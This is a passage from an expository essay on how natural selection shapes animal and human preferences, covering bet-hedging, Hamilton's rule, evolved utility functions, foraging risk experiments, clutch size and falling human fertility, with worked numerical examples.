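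An animal that misjudges probabilities can make the same choices. McNamara showed that selection in effect gives more weight to years in which the whole population does badly. In the population of bet-hedgers, a harsh winter has a weight of 60% instead of its true probability of 50%. With that weight, gambling is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 2 offspring, the same as playing safe.

Okasha compares this with theories of choice in which people's "decision weights" differ from the true probabilities. These theories allow for Allais's distinction between valuing an outcome and disliking risk, and Okasha finds a similar one in biology. A safe feeding habit may spread because each additional bit of food yields fewer extra chicks, or because swings in chick numbers shared by birds of the same type slow that type's growth. The parallel is close, but it doesn't show that animals have distorted beliefs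 or dislike risk, since Curry's utility function produces the same choices from accurate probabilities.

To use Curry's function, an animal would need to know how the rest of the population was doing, which Okasha thinks is probably impossible for most organisms. Selection may instead have produced animals that value their own offspring, or things like food and sex that lead to offspring. If so, he concludes, we should expect violations of expected utility theory.

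That conclusion needs a further step, because an animal that simply maximised its expected number of offspring would obey the theory, though it would sometimes make choices that selection disfavours. To violate the theory, it would have to react differently to separate and shared risks, perhaps by being especially cautious about the weather. Robson still sees value in such models because they suggest hypotheses about how people's preferences depend on one another that economists would otherwise be unlikely to consider.

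### Relatives and Hamilton's rule

A bird that gives up some of its own breeding to feed its sibling's chicks has fewer offspring. The habit can still spread, because the sibling may carry it too.

Suppose each bird has one sibling nearby, and every bird would raise 2 offspring without help. A helper gives up 1 offspring so that its sibling can raise 3 more. Each bird copies its habit from one of its two parents at random, parents pair up regardless of habit, and helpers make up 20% of the population. Half the time, two siblings copy the same parent, so they have the same habit. The rest of the time, the second sibling has a 20% chance of being a helper, like any other bird in the population. So a helper's sibling is also a helper with probability ½ + ½ × 0.2 = 0.6, and a non-helper's sibling is a helper with probability ½ × 0.2 = 0.1.

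| | Helper | Non-helper |
|---|---|---|
| Offspring without any help | 2 | 2 |
| Cost of helping | −1 | 0 |
| Average gain from a sibling's help | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 |
| Average number of own offspring | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Helping therefore spreads. If birds instead met neighbours at random, every bird would have the same 20% chance of receiving help, and helpers would average 1.6 offspring and non-helpers 2.6.

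The general condition follows from the table. Skyrms (2002), in *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"*, derives it from the chances of meeting each type. Helpers do better if their extra chance of receiving help, multiplied by the benefit, is greater than the cost. Relatedness, in this derivation, is that extra chance, which here is 0.6 − 0.1 = ½. So a helping habit spreads if

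relatedness × benefit > cost

This is Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist William Hamilton. In the example, ½ × 3 is greater than 1. If the sibling gained only 1.5 offspring, ½ × 1.5 = 0.75 would be less than 1 and the habit would decline. The proportion of helpers cancels out, so the result would be the same whether they were 1% or 90% of the population. Skyrms cites Hamilton's remark that kinship is only one way to produce the necessary correlation. Helpers would benefit just as much if they recognised one another, or if the gene for helping also made them prefer the same habitat.

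Inclusive fitness gives the same answer by counting help from the giver's side. It is an animal's own reproduction without the help it receives, plus the effects of its actions on others' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. A helper's inclusive fitness is 2 − 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.5, and a non-helper's is 2. Both figures are 0.3 lower than the birds' average numbers of offspring because they leave out the help any bird can expect, whether or not it helps. The difference between the types is still 0.5, because the extra help a strategy's users get from one another equals the extra help they give. Skyrms therefore treats inclusive fitness as another way to calculate ordinary expected fitness.

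The definition counts only the effects of an animal's own actions, so a bird's fitness excludes nephews and nieces that its sibling would have raised anyway. Textbooks often add a relative's entire reproductive success, and Skyrms found that Hamilton used this shortcut in a 1971 paper. It happened to cause no error there, but Skyrms gives a case where it does. Two clones each get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does, and a lone defector gets 7 while its partner gets 1. Clones always behave alike, so cooperators do better, getting 3 while defectors get 2. Adding the partner's whole payoff gives each clone 6 for joint cooperation, 4 for joint defection and 8 in a mixed pair. Defection then seems better whenever most others cooperate, although a clone that defects never meets a cooperator.

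### Whether individuals maximise a single quantity

Hamilton's rule predicts which habit will spread. In *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy*, Paternotte (2020) asks whether animals in social settings also behave as if each were maximising some quantity. He separates this question from the claim that natural selection maximises a population's average fitness, which does not hold in general. For example, if the birds met at random, a population of helpers would average 4 offspring each, but non-helpers would spread until the average fell to 2.

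Grafen has made the most sustained attempt to justify describing individuals as maximisers. In his "Formal Darwinism" programme, he proves links between changes in gene frequencies and individuals who solve an optimisation problem, without assuming in advance what they optimise. For social behaviour, he concludes that the quantity individuals maximise is approximately inclusive fitness, provided that the effects of different neighbours on an animal's fitness simply add up. The biologists Laurent Lehmann and François Rousset replied in 2014 that individuals in a social setting could be described as maximising many different quantities. Grafen answered that their result depended on restrictive conditions too.

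In 2016, Okasha and the philosopher Johannes Martens took a more concrete approach by working out which behaviour selection favours in a particular game, then looking for a utility function that would lead rational players to the same behaviour. Inclusive fitness works as that function in the ordinary helping game, but not in some games where the value of an action depends on what the partner does.

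One of Paternotte's examples shows the failure. Suppose half-siblings, with a relatedness of ¼, hunt in pairs. Each gets 2 if both hunt large prey, 1 if both hunt small prey, and nothing if they choose differently. If a quarter of the population hunts large prey, a large-prey hunter has a partner that hunts the same prey 44% of the time, and a small-prey hunter does 81% of the time. The first row of the table gives their average success. The other two rows give the expected utility of a rational player who believes that any partner has a one-in-four chance of hunting large prey.

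| | Large prey | Small prey | Favoured choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success under selection | 0.875 | 0.8125 | Large |
| Own payoff plus ¼ of partner's | 0.625 | 0.9375 | Small |
| Grafen's 1979 utility function | 0.875 | 0.8125 | Large |

The second row uses the common version of inclusive fitness, which adds a share of the partner's whole payoff, and it leads to the wrong choice of prey. The third row uses a function that Grafen proposed in 1979. The player gives a weight of ¾ to its actual payoff and ¼ to the payoff it would have had if its partner had chosen the same action. The resulting expected utilities exactly match success under selection, and Paternotte proves that this holds in every two-player, two-action game. The function does not refer to the partner's welfare. It represents an animal that cares about its own payoff and asks, in part, what would happen if its relative behaved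 the same way.

Paternotte then argues that Grafen's function fails in a game with three actions, where players can cooperate a lot, a little or not at all. He claims that full cooperation is always a rational equilibrium in this game, but that its stability under selection depends on relatedness. But his own formulas imply that once nearly everyone cooperates fully, full cooperation resists invasion at every level of relatedness. Relatedness affects only how common full cooperation must be before it starts to spread. The example therefore doesn't settle whether Grafen's function works in games with more than two actions.

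A generalised form of Hamilton's rule holds in every game, but this may not settle the matter in favour of inclusive fitness. In this form, the benefit and cost are statistical measures of how well an animal's genes, and its partner's, predict its reproductive success. These measures depend partly on what the rest of the population does, so an individual doesn't control them and, Okasha objected, can't be maximising them.

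Paternotte replies that relatedness is also a population statistic, and few people object to its use in inclusive fitness. A utility function can contain weights that the agent neither controls nor cares about, just as a model of a generous person can include a number for the strength of her sympathy. Martens similarly objected that the generalised function makes a selfish player's utility depend on a bonus it would have received only by helping. Paternotte points out that economists already accept models of regret, in which people care about what another choice would have brought them.

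These replies show that such a utility function is permissible but very unstable. Suppose an animal can help a full sibling at a cost of 1 to itself and a benefit of 1 to the sibling, and each gains a bonus of 1 if both help. In the generalised rule, the benefit of helping is 1.33 when helpers are very rare and 1.67 when everyone helps, while the cost falls from 0.67 to 0.33. The animal's supposed preferences would therefore change as helping spread, even if the animal itself stayed the same. The generalised rule correctly describes selection, but it is a weaker basis for saying that an animal has one lasting goal.

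Schulz raises a difficulty about changing preferences that goes beyond social behaviour. The zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so a theorist can't compare its values before and after a change of preferences. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and later comes to prefer coffee. A theorist could assign 100 to tea before the change and 1 to coffee afterwards, or 1 to tea and 100 to coffee. Both versions would describe her choices equally well, so the theorist can't tell from the numbers whether the change made her better off. Fitness, however, has a fixed meaning in terms of offspring, so a biologist can compare an animal's fitness before and after it digs a burrow.

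Schulz concludes that fitness and utility lead to the same outcomes only if the problem involves a single, unchanging utility function, or if there is some way to compare different ones, such as a measure of pleasure in the brain. The two must also rank the options alike, and selection must not get stuck on a local peak. Grafen's function avoids the comparison problem because it measures every payoff in offspring, but the birds' own wants, for food, warmth or the company of their siblings, have no common unit.

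## Why evolution made animals want food and comfort, not only offspring

Birds want food, warmth and the company of other birds but, as far as anyone can tell, not high lifetime reproductive success. Biologists call food and warmth proximate goals. Animals want them for their own sake, and evolved to do so because wanting them raised their ancestors' fitness. But if selection favours the types that leave the most descendants, it is not obvious why animals don't simply want descendants.

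*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) shows that a desire for descendants alone would be best for an animal that fully understood the world. It would eat exactly when eating helped it to reproduce, and a separate liking for food could only make its choices worse. But no animal understands the world that well. For example, a random sexual encounter between humans has about a 2% chance of leading to a successful birth, and the chance varies with the partner's health and age. Mutation and selection can easily make a sexual urge stronger or weaker, but they are much less likely to produce a brain that contains these figures from birth.

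### Why animals rank outcomes at all

An animal could do without wants if it inherited a fixed response to every situation. Robson counts the rules this would require if the animal is offered two foods at a time and must always take the better one. With N foods there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 foods need 4,950 rules. An animal that attaches a value to each food needs only 100 values and some way of comparing them. Adding one more food would require 100 more rules but only one more value.

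Fixed responses also fail when circumstances change faster than natural selection can adjust them. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, describe a forager that must choose which foods to look for and where to look. The animal could inherit a habit of going to the best places if they stayed the same for thousands of generations. When they change within its lifetime, it has to find them itself, but it can still inherit a liking for the right mixture of foods.

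Suppose a bird's rate of reproduction depends on the square root of the product of the berries and insects it eats. The bird does best by dividing its time equally between the two foods and using the best site for each. If a flood moves the berries from the stream to the hill, the bird must change sites, but its taste for a mixed diet still helps it reproduce.

### The two-armed bandit

*Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) uses a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines with unknown odds, to work out what an animal must inherit to cope with unfamiliar options. Each option yields varying amounts of food, and the animal's rate of eating determines its expected rate of offspring. The animal can't inherit knowledge of which option is better, because the options are new, but it can inherit a tendency to value food according to the offspring it leads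 to, because that relationship has stayed the same.

Suppose the bird that had to choose between a safe and a rich feeding site inherits an enjoyment of food that rises in line with the expected number of chicks. It could try each site 100 times and then stay with the one it enjoyed more on average. Its chance of choosing the wrong site would be less than one in a thousand. If the trial took up only a small part of the bird's life, the bird would lose almost nothing by it.

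This bird never estimates a probability. Robson proves that a simple rule of this general kind, with the right utility function built in, is enough for evolutionary success when the choice recurs many times.

He also proves the converse, that any rule which succeeds for every possible pair of options must implicitly contain that utility function. Suppose the bird values 4 units of food at 0.6 instead of the correct 0.5, on a scale where 1 unit scores 0 and 9 units score 1. If one site always yields 4 units and another yields 9 units with a 55% chance and 1 unit otherwise, the bird will choose the first, which gives 2.5 chicks, although the second averages 2.65. Any other error in how it values food would also lead to a mistake in some environment.

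A bird's fitness depends on how many chicks it raises, but it raises too few to learn much if it counts them instead of valuing food. In an example from Robson and Robalino, option A yields 2 offspring with probability ⅔ and 1 otherwise, and option B yields 2 with probability ⅓ and 1 otherwise. An animal tries each once, picks whichever gave more offspring, and tosses a coin if they tie. It chooses B, the worse option, a third of the time.

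Animals with an inborn preference for A average 1.67 offspring, while those that experiment average 1.56 after their trial. If each animal's luck is independent, the first group outnumbers the second by about four to one after 20 generations. In effect, the inborn preference draws on the results of many ancestors' lives instead of a single trial.

Robson compares this with the chess program Deep Blue. The program couldn't follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it gave scores to pieces and positions that tended to lead to a win. A program that can look only a few moves ahead plays better if it gives a high score to capturing a queen, even though the object of chess is checkmate.

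In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, the philosopher and economist Jack Vromen doubts that the problem Robson describes ever arose, and objects that Robson offers no evidence that repeated gambles of this kind put selection pressure on our ancestors. This is a fair criticism of the historical claim. Robson cites a two-armed bandit experiment in which great tits gave up some immediate food to learn about the options and came within 5% of the best possible return. The experiment shows that animals can deal with such problems, but not that these problems are why animals have utility functions.

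### Rayo and Robson's model

The bandit argument explains why an animal should value food according to its effect on offspring. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, go further and show that the best value to place on food can differ from that effect. They use the principal-agent problem from economics, in which one party (the principal) sets the terms under which another (the agent) acts. In their model, the principal is nature, a metaphor for the long-run result of natural selection, and the agent is an individual animal or person.

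Fitness depends on the agent's action, x, and on the state of the world, σ:

y = φ(x, σ)

Neither nature nor the individual knows σ. Nature has a signal, s, which represents features of the environment that have stayed constant over evolutionary time, such as the energy in fatty food. The individual has a signal, t, which represents local conditions, such as the position and strength of its prey. Nature first sets the utility function based on s. The individual then observes t and takes the action with the highest expected utility, and σ then determines its fitness.

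If an individual were born knowing how its choices affect its number of offspring, its utility could simply be that number. People, for example, are not born knowing that a partner's immune system affects their children's health. Instead, partners with compatible immune systems seem to smell good to them.

The other solution is a utility function that depends on every detail of t and assigns 1 to the best action and 0 to all others. This would turn the individual into an automaton. Some preferences do vary with circumstances, such as enjoying a cold drink more when hot, but Rayo and Robson find it unrealistic that evolution could provide for every situation.

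In the remaining case, the individual doesn't know s, and its utility function can't depend on t. Rayo and Robson prove that under certain conditions the following function still leads to the best action given both signals:

U = y + α(x, s)

The term α represents a liking for the action itself, beyond its expected effect on offspring. The conditions are that higher signals indicate higher states, that a higher state makes more of the action worthwhile, and that each additional amount of the action helps less. With several kinds of action, doing more of one must not make another less worthwhile.

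### Food with a value of its own

Rayo and Robson apply the model to work and leisure, and their example can be adapted to a foraging bird. The bird gathers x units of food, each worth σ units of fitness, and the effort and danger of gathering reduce fitness by x²/2. Fitness is σx − x²/2, so the best amount to gather equals the best estimate of σ. Suppose the experience of the bird's ancestors suggests that σ is 10 and its own experience suggests 6. If the two estimates are equally reliable, the best estimate is 8.

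A bird that wanted only offspring would rely on its own estimate and gather 6 units. The calculation of a liking that corrects this has three steps:

1. For each amount x, find the local signal at which x would be the best choice. Since x must be halfway between 10 and t, this signal is t = 2x − 10.
2. Find how much fitness a bird with only that signal would expect from a little more food. This is t − x, or x − 10 per unit.
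3. Set the liking for a little more food to cancel that expectation. This gives 10 − x per unit, which adds up to a total liking of 10x − x²/2.

The bird's expected utility is then (6x − x²/2) + (10x − x²/2) = 16x − x², which is highest at x = 8.

| What the bird does | Food gathered | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises offspring on its own evidence | 6 | 30 |
| Gathers the amount its ancestors' experience favours | 10 | 30 |
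| Maximises offspring plus the liking for food | 8 | 32 |

By its own estimate, the third bird gives up fitness for food, since it expects 16 units of fitness from gathering 8 and would expect 18 from gathering 6. It does better than the first bird because its liking for food carries information the bird has in no other form.

The strength of the liking depends on how reliable the two sources of information are. If λ is the weight that the best estimate gives to ancestral experience, the liking is

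α = λ/(1 − λ) × (10x − x²/2)

With equal reliability, λ is 0.5 and the multiplier is 1. If ancestral experience is four times as reliable, λ is 0.8, the multiplier is 4, and the bird gathers 9.2 units. If ancestral experience is useless, the multiplier is 0 and the bird should want only offspring.

The liking can be weak even where food is very valuable. If the bird also estimated a value of 10 from its own experience, it would gather 10 units without encouragement, and at that point the liking would not make a little more food any more appealing. Rayo and Robson give an anecdotal example, which does not test the theory, of a hiker on Baffin Island who fears polar bears more than rivers despite believing that rivers pose the greater total danger. An inborn fear of bears can be strong because people rarely have a good reason to approach one, but they often have a good reason to cross a river,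 so it is better to leave more of that decision to their judgement.

In the model, the bird also has more foresight than a real bird probably has, because its utility still includes expected offspring. Liking completely replaces offspring only in the limit where the individual's own information is worthless by comparison. Rayo and Robson also concede that evolution may have arrived at this arrangement by accident. They show that it would have worked, but not that it was the only possible solution.

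### Correcting mistakes at the margin

Samuelson and Swinkels reach a similar conclusion by assuming that animals misread their evidence. In their model, an animal accepts or rejects an option, such as a piece of food. The animal survives to breed with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. Survival has a utility of 1, and accepting adds a utility of y.

Suppose the animal can see p exactly, and p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The true value of q is always ⅓, but the animal doesn't know this and guesses at random between 0 and 1. With no liking for the food itself, it survives half the time. A liking of ⅓ works best and raises survival to 52.5%. An animal that knew q would survive 55.6% of the time, so the liking recovers nearly half of the survival lost by not knowing q.

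The figure of ⅓ comes from the cases in which the animal is undecided. With that liking, it is undecided when its guess at q is ⅓ higher than p. In those cases p averages ⅓, which is the true value of q, so accepting and rejecting are equally good. In general, the best y satisfies

E(p − q | estimated difference = −y) = 0

The formula means that whenever the animal is undecided, the options should in fact be equally good on average. A liking only has to correct close decisions, because a small change in utility doesn't alter the others. Samuelson and Swinkels describe an animal that overestimates an option's value on average but underestimates it in close cases, so the best utility function encourages the animal to accept the option even more often.

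This reasoning also explains urges that leave little room for judgement. People can hold off blinking for only a few seconds. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest this is because we are unlikely ever to have reliable information that not blinking would be a good idea.

An animal can even benefit from feeling discomfort when it passes something up. Suppose our ancestors could judge the dangers of a hunt fairly well, but were poor at judging whether they could safely skip a meal, because famines were rare and unpredictable. A strong liking for meat would have made them eat when they should, but also go on hunts that were too dangerous. A moderate liking, combined with discomfort at the sight of uneaten meat, would have encouraged eating without encouraging reckless hunting. This would explain why people find cashews on the table harder to resist than cashews in the cupboard.

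### Korb and Brumley's simulation

In *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, Korb and Brumley (2015) argue that a liking can be connected with an act's value even if it makes up for mistakes about that value. If animals underestimate the benefits of good acts and the harm of bad ones, the likings that correct these mistakes will be positive for good acts and negative for bad ones. Korb and Brumley attribute the opposing view, that such likings have no connection with value, to Samuelson and Swinkels and to Rayo and Robson.

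Korb and Brumley tested the idea with simulated agents on a grid of 41 by 41 squares. Each run began with 40 agents and lasted 501 steps. To decide whether to choose act A, an agent subtracted its predicted chance of reproducing by the alternative from its predicted chance by A, then added its inherited utility for A. It chose A if the total was more than zero. Successful agents placed a copy of themselves, with small random changes, in a neighbouring square if the square was empty. Korb and Brumley ran each setting 30 times and replaced any run in which the population died out.

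In the first experiment, utilities could evolve but predictions could not. The correlation between an agent's utility for A and its number of offspring was −0.0125 when agents overestimated A, about zero when they judged it correctly, and +0.0120 when they underestimated it. The positive and negative correlations were statistically significant, but each accounts for less than 0.02% of the variation in offspring. They also compare different agents' utilities for the same act, whereas the dispute is about whether better acts have higher utilities. And when the correlation was positive, the agents underestimated both acts by the same amount, so the difference between their estimates, which guided their choices, was already correct.

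In the second experiment, predictions could evolve too, and Korb and Brumley varied which began to evolve first. The table shows the average utility for A at the end of the runs.

| What evolved | A underestimated at first | A judged correctly at first | A overestimated at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility first, predictions from step 150 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Both from the start | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
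| Predictions first, utility from step 150 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Neither | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Korb and Brumley take this as support for the idea that animals first acted on feelings and only later learned to predict. Those feelings would have had to favour fit acts from the beginning, and would have remained after prediction evolved. The order mattered in the simulation. Utility had the same time to evolve in the first two rows, but ended up higher when predictions started later.

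The simulation is still a weak test of the theory, because each act had a fixed chance of success within each run. Samuelson and Swinkels had already set this case aside as trivial, since selection then only has to reward the right act. If act A is better, any utility high enough to make agents choose it works equally well, so a high average utility may mean only that agents with low utilities died out.

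The disagreement is also smaller than Korb and Brumley suggest. Samuelson and Swinkels expect acts with a large expected value to have a large utility, and give the urge to flee from dangerous animals as an example. The models rule out a simple proportion between liking and fitness, but allow the two to rise and fall together.

### Decision utility and experienced utility

People often expect a choice to make them happier than it does. Psychologists have found that people expect to be much happier if they move to California, although Californians are no happier than anyone else. They distinguish decision utility, the value that guides a choice, from experienced utility, the satisfaction that follows it. *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) argues that selection may have made the two differ because pleasure has limits and people can't reliably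 detect small differences in it.

A simpler model in Robson and Robalino shows why these limits matter. An animal chooses between two outcomes but can tell only which band of values each one falls into. If both fall into the same band, it picks at random. With one boundary, placed at the median of the outcomes it usually meets, it chooses wrongly a quarter of the time. With nine boundaries that divide the outcomes into ten equally likely bands, it is wrong one time in twenty. But if conditions improve so much that every outcome falls into the top band, it is wrong half the time, so the boundaries need to move as the animal's circumstances change.

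In Robson and Samuelson's model, a person makes one choice now and another later, and total fitness is the sum of the two results. When errors of perception are very small, the best utility function gives maximum utility to any total above a threshold and minimum utility to any total below it. After the first result, the threshold moves to the total the person can now expect.

For example, suppose a good choice in each of two periods yields 10 on average, so the first threshold is 20. If luck raises the first result to 13, the threshold rises to 23. A final total of 21 now feels like a failure, though it would have counted as a success at the first choice. If the first result is only 7, the threshold falls to 17, and a total of 18 feels like a success. On average, people who expected great happiness or misery end up feeling less of it than they expected.

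This adjustment works only if the person does not foresee it. In the example, satisfaction at the end depends only on luck in the second period, so someone who knew this would see no reason to choose well in the first. It is therefore useful for decision utility to be an inaccurate guide to how people will feel.

Brain studies give some support to the idea that wanting and enjoyment are separate. Robson and Robalino describe an experiment in which researchers inferred two monkeys' utility curves from their choices between gambles for juice. When the monkeys unexpectedly received juice, the firing of their dopamine neurons closely followed those curves. Enjoyment of food seems to depend more on the brain's opioid receptors than on dopamine. But dopamine's exact role is still disputed, and neither finding shows whether the separation evolved for the reason Robson and Samuelson propose.

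### Vicarious selectors and the ancestral environment

The psychologist Donald T. Campbell used the more general term "vicarious selectors" for internal tests that stand in for natural selection. A bird's sense of taste is one example, because it makes the bird spit out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. Campbell was also the first to use the term "evolutionary epistemology" for the study of knowledge as a product of evolution, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology*.

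One selector can also stand in for another. A bird that remembers a berry's bitter taste can reject the next one by sight, and an animal that can imagine the result of an action may not need to try it. Heylighen (1993) describes how new levels of selectors can make a system more intelligent and adaptive.

Every test of this kind responds to a sign of fitness, not fitness itself. Sweetness was a reliable sign of energy when it came from ripe fruit, but saccharin tastes sweet and provides no energy. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that moths fly towards light because doing so once brought them together with other moths. Electric lamps now attract them whether or not this helps them mate.

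All proximate goals depend on the environment staying similar to the one in which they evolved. Rayo and Robson claim only that their utility function would have produced the best choices in hunter-gatherer societies, and warn that it may not do so under modern conditions, including the availability of contraception.

A liking that was once useful can become harmful. Suppose food becomes so plentiful that an extra unit is worth only 2 units of fitness, and the foraging bird correctly learns this from experience. If it wanted only offspring, it would gather 2 units of food and gain 2 in fitness. But because it inherited a liking for food based on an ancestral value of 10, it gathers 6 units and loses 6 in fitness. Selection may eventually weaken the liking in its descendants, but the bird itself will keep gathering too much.

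## Whether animals and people act as fitness maximisers

Animals' wants are only proxies for fitness, so biologists have to measure how closely their behaviour matches that of a fitness maximiser. Some of the best evidence comes from small birds, because researchers can count their eggs and control how hungry they are. The evidence hardest to reconcile with fitness maximisation comes from people.

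### Clutch size in great tits

In 1954 the ornithologist David Lack proposed that each female bird lays the number of eggs that yields the most surviving young. If she laid fewer, she would raise fewer young than she could, and if she laid more, she couldn't feed them all.

Biologists have tested this on great tits near Oxford, where they have recorded nests for decades and can count the young that survive to breed in the same wood. The average clutch there has varied between years from 7.7 to 12.1 eggs, because all the birds adjust to the season. Even so, they lay fewer eggs on average than would give the most surviving young.

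Boyce and Perrins (1987), in *Optimizing Great Tit Clutch Size in a Fluctuating Environment*, attributed the shortfall to differences between years. When few young survive, birds with large clutches suffer much more than birds with small ones. This "bad-years effect" lowers the average success of large clutches and makes it more variable. The measure of fitness that best predicted the average clutch size was the geometric mean, which is lowered by bad luck that a whole type shares.

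In an invented example, half of all years are good and half are bad, half of the mothers survive from one year to the next, and daughters breed at one year old.

| | Small clutch | Large clutch |
|---|---|---|
| Daughters that live to breed, good year | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Daughters that live to breed, bad year | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average over both kinds of year | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Long-run growth factor per year | 1.039 | 1.025 |

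The large clutch produces more daughters on average. But if birds with large clutches and birds with small clutches start in equal numbers, those with small clutches will outnumber the others by two to one after 50 years.

The result depends on how long the mothers live. If 80% of them survived each year, the two types would multiply equally fast. With any higher survival, the large-clutch type would multiply faster, because a mother who breeds many times has already spread her risk over good and bad years.

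Boyce and Perrins also considered whether birds lay fewer eggs than they could because raising a large brood shortens the parents' lives. They concluded that this effect was neither necessary nor sufficient to explain the clutch sizes. Other researchers have added chicks to nests or removed them. In some of these studies parents did best with their original number of chicks, and in others they could have raised more.

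Great tits therefore come close to maximising fitness if fitness means long-run growth, but not if it means the average number of surviving young. Boyce and Perrins had good reason to prefer the long-run measure, because they could check separately that bad years hurt large clutches most. Without such a check, a biologist could justify almost any clutch size by choosing a suitable definition of fitness.

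### Hungry birds and the energy budget rule

The bird that had to gamble at the rich feeding site to survive the night was following the energy budget rule, which the biologist David Stephens set out in 1981. Under this rule, a bird choosing between a fixed amount of food and a variable amount with the same average should take the fixed amount if that is enough to get it through the night, and the variable amount if it isn't.

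Caraco (1981), in *Energy Budgets, Risk and Foraging Preferences in Dark-Eyed Juncos (Junco hyemalis)*, tested this idea on four juncos, small North American songbirds. A junco in his aviary needed about 765 millet seeds a day. It ate 163 in the first hour and a half of daylight, which left 602 to find. Caraco then withheld food for one, two or four hours and controlled how fast seeds arrived for the rest of the day.

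In each experiment, the bird first visited each of two feeding stations 12 times to learn what they offered. One might always give 4 seeds, while the other gave either none or 8 with equal odds. The bird then chose between the stations 25 times, and Caraco counted a preference if it picked the same one at least 18 times. He ran 84 of these experiments.

| | Food plentiful | Food just sufficient | Food too scarce |
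|---|---|---|---|
| Hours without food | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Seeds per hour afterwards | 120 | 90 | 60 |
| Seeds obtainable by dark (602 needed) | 900 | 585 | 270 |
| Experiments in which the bird preferred the fixed reward | 26 | 11 | 0 |
| Experiments in which it preferred the variable reward | 2 | 3 | 19 |
| Experiments with no clear preference | 6 | 16 | 1 |

These results fit the rule well, but the design had a flaw. Kacelnik and Bateson (1996) explain in *Risky Theories* that Caraco made the wait after each reward proportional to its size. This kept the birds on the intended budget, but it made the variable station vary in waiting time as well as food. Gambling also couldn't save a hungry bird, because a junco that won 8 seeds had to wait twice as long for its next turn as one that received 4. The juncos may have been following a habit that is useful in the wild but had no benefit in the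 aviary.

Caraco and his colleagues removed the flaw in 1990 by changing the temperature instead of the food supply. Yellow-eyed juncos chose between 4 seeds and an even chance of 1 or 7. They preferred the gamble at 1°C, when they needed more energy to keep warm, and the fixed reward at 19°C.

The rule has less support in other species. Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed 59 papers on 28 species, including bees, fish, birds and mammals. Nineteen studies varied both the amount of food on offer and how well supplied the animals were. Fourteen found at least some shift towards gambling when food was short, but only eight found a complete reversal. Kacelnik and Bateson suspected the true support was weaker, since researchers who find no effect are less likely to publish.

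The rule did even worse when the waiting time varied. In theory it applies there too, but no experiment convincingly showed that hunger changed the animals' preference. They almost always preferred the variable wait, however well fed they were.

*Social class influences degree of variance sensitivity in wild Siberian jays* (2010) notes that few studies had shown individual animals changing their preferences as the rule predicts. By 2013 most published studies had failed to find the change, and the proportion of failures was rising. The original theory also assumed, implausibly, that animals know the odds.

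Kacelnik and Bateson favour an explanation based on perception. According to Weber's law, the error in judging a quantity grows in proportion to the quantity. An animal therefore remembers small outcomes more precisely than large ones, and when it recalls a variable option, it more often recalls a value below the average than above it. This makes a variable food supply seem poor and a variable wait seem short, so the animal avoids the first and prefers the second, as most animals do. But the theory does not explain why hunger would affect these choices, so the experiments in which it did still support the fitness account.

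Caraco warned against applying his results too widely. His birds lived in comfort and faced sudden shortages. An animal in a permanently poor habitat might survive better by using less energy and continuing to avoid risks.

### Herders and pessimism

People who depend on animals for food face a similar choice. In arid northern Kenya, goat herds grow about three times as fast as camel herds, even allowing for the many goats that die in droughts. A herder who wanted the largest expected herd would keep only goats. Ruth Mace and Alasdair Houston found that herders prefer a mixture, and that households above a certain level of wealth switch heavily to camels. A household with a mixed herd, mostly camels, has nearly a 70% chance of surviving in the long term, compared with 0.4% for one with only goats.

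In a recent model of such choices, selection shapes two parts of a decision separately. One part is a set of proximate values, which translate food or income into survival and births. The other is probability weighting, which gives bad outcomes more influence than their true odds warrant. The weighting is needed because the proximate values cover only one period at a time, so they take no account of the damage that swings between years do to long-run growth. If the swings affect only one rate of birth or survival and are small, the long-run growth rate is approximately

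r ≈ ln λ − s²σ²/(2λ²)

Here λ is the growth factor under average conditions, σ² is the variance of the fluctuating rate, and s is how strongly λ responds to that rate. The last term is the amount by which variability reduces growth.

The formula gives a long-run growth factor of 1.93 for the risky birds, which leave either 1 or 3.5 offspring depending on the winter. This is a little above the exact 1.87 because the swings in their number of offspring are not small. A bird could come very close to the exact figure by giving the good winter a weight of 35% instead of 50%, because 0.35 × 3.5 + 0.65 × 1 = 1.875.

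The model gives an evolutionary reason for the pessimism that economists build into some theories of choice, but it is purely theoretical, and the experimental evidence on people fits it only partly. In most experiments, people also give too much weight to small chances of very good outcomes, as buyers of lottery tickets do, which pessimism can't explain. Selection also wouldn't favour much pessimism about risks that strike individuals independently, so an animal that applied the same pessimism to every risk would often be too cautious.

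### The fall in human fertility

Extra food usually lets a bird raise more chicks, but people have had fewer children as they have grown richer. *Two universal pathways in demographic transition* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which death rates fall first and the population grows quickly. Births then decline to about two per woman, and in many countries they keep falling. According to *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (2026), most people now live in countries with fewer than 2.1 children per woman, the level needed to replace the population.

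Human behavioural ecology studies people with methods developed for other animals. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (2016) explains that the field treats family decisions much as economists do, except that it takes fitness to be the utility people maximise. Modern fertility clearly does not maximise fitness, which is a problem for the field.

Economists have an easier task because they can include things other than fitness in the utility function. Gary Becker proposed that parents value both how many children they have and the children's "quality", which includes education. As *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* explains, this accounts for richer parents who have fewer children and spend more on each. The same behaviour could maximise fitness only if the spending eventually produced more descendants.

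### Whether small families have more descendants later

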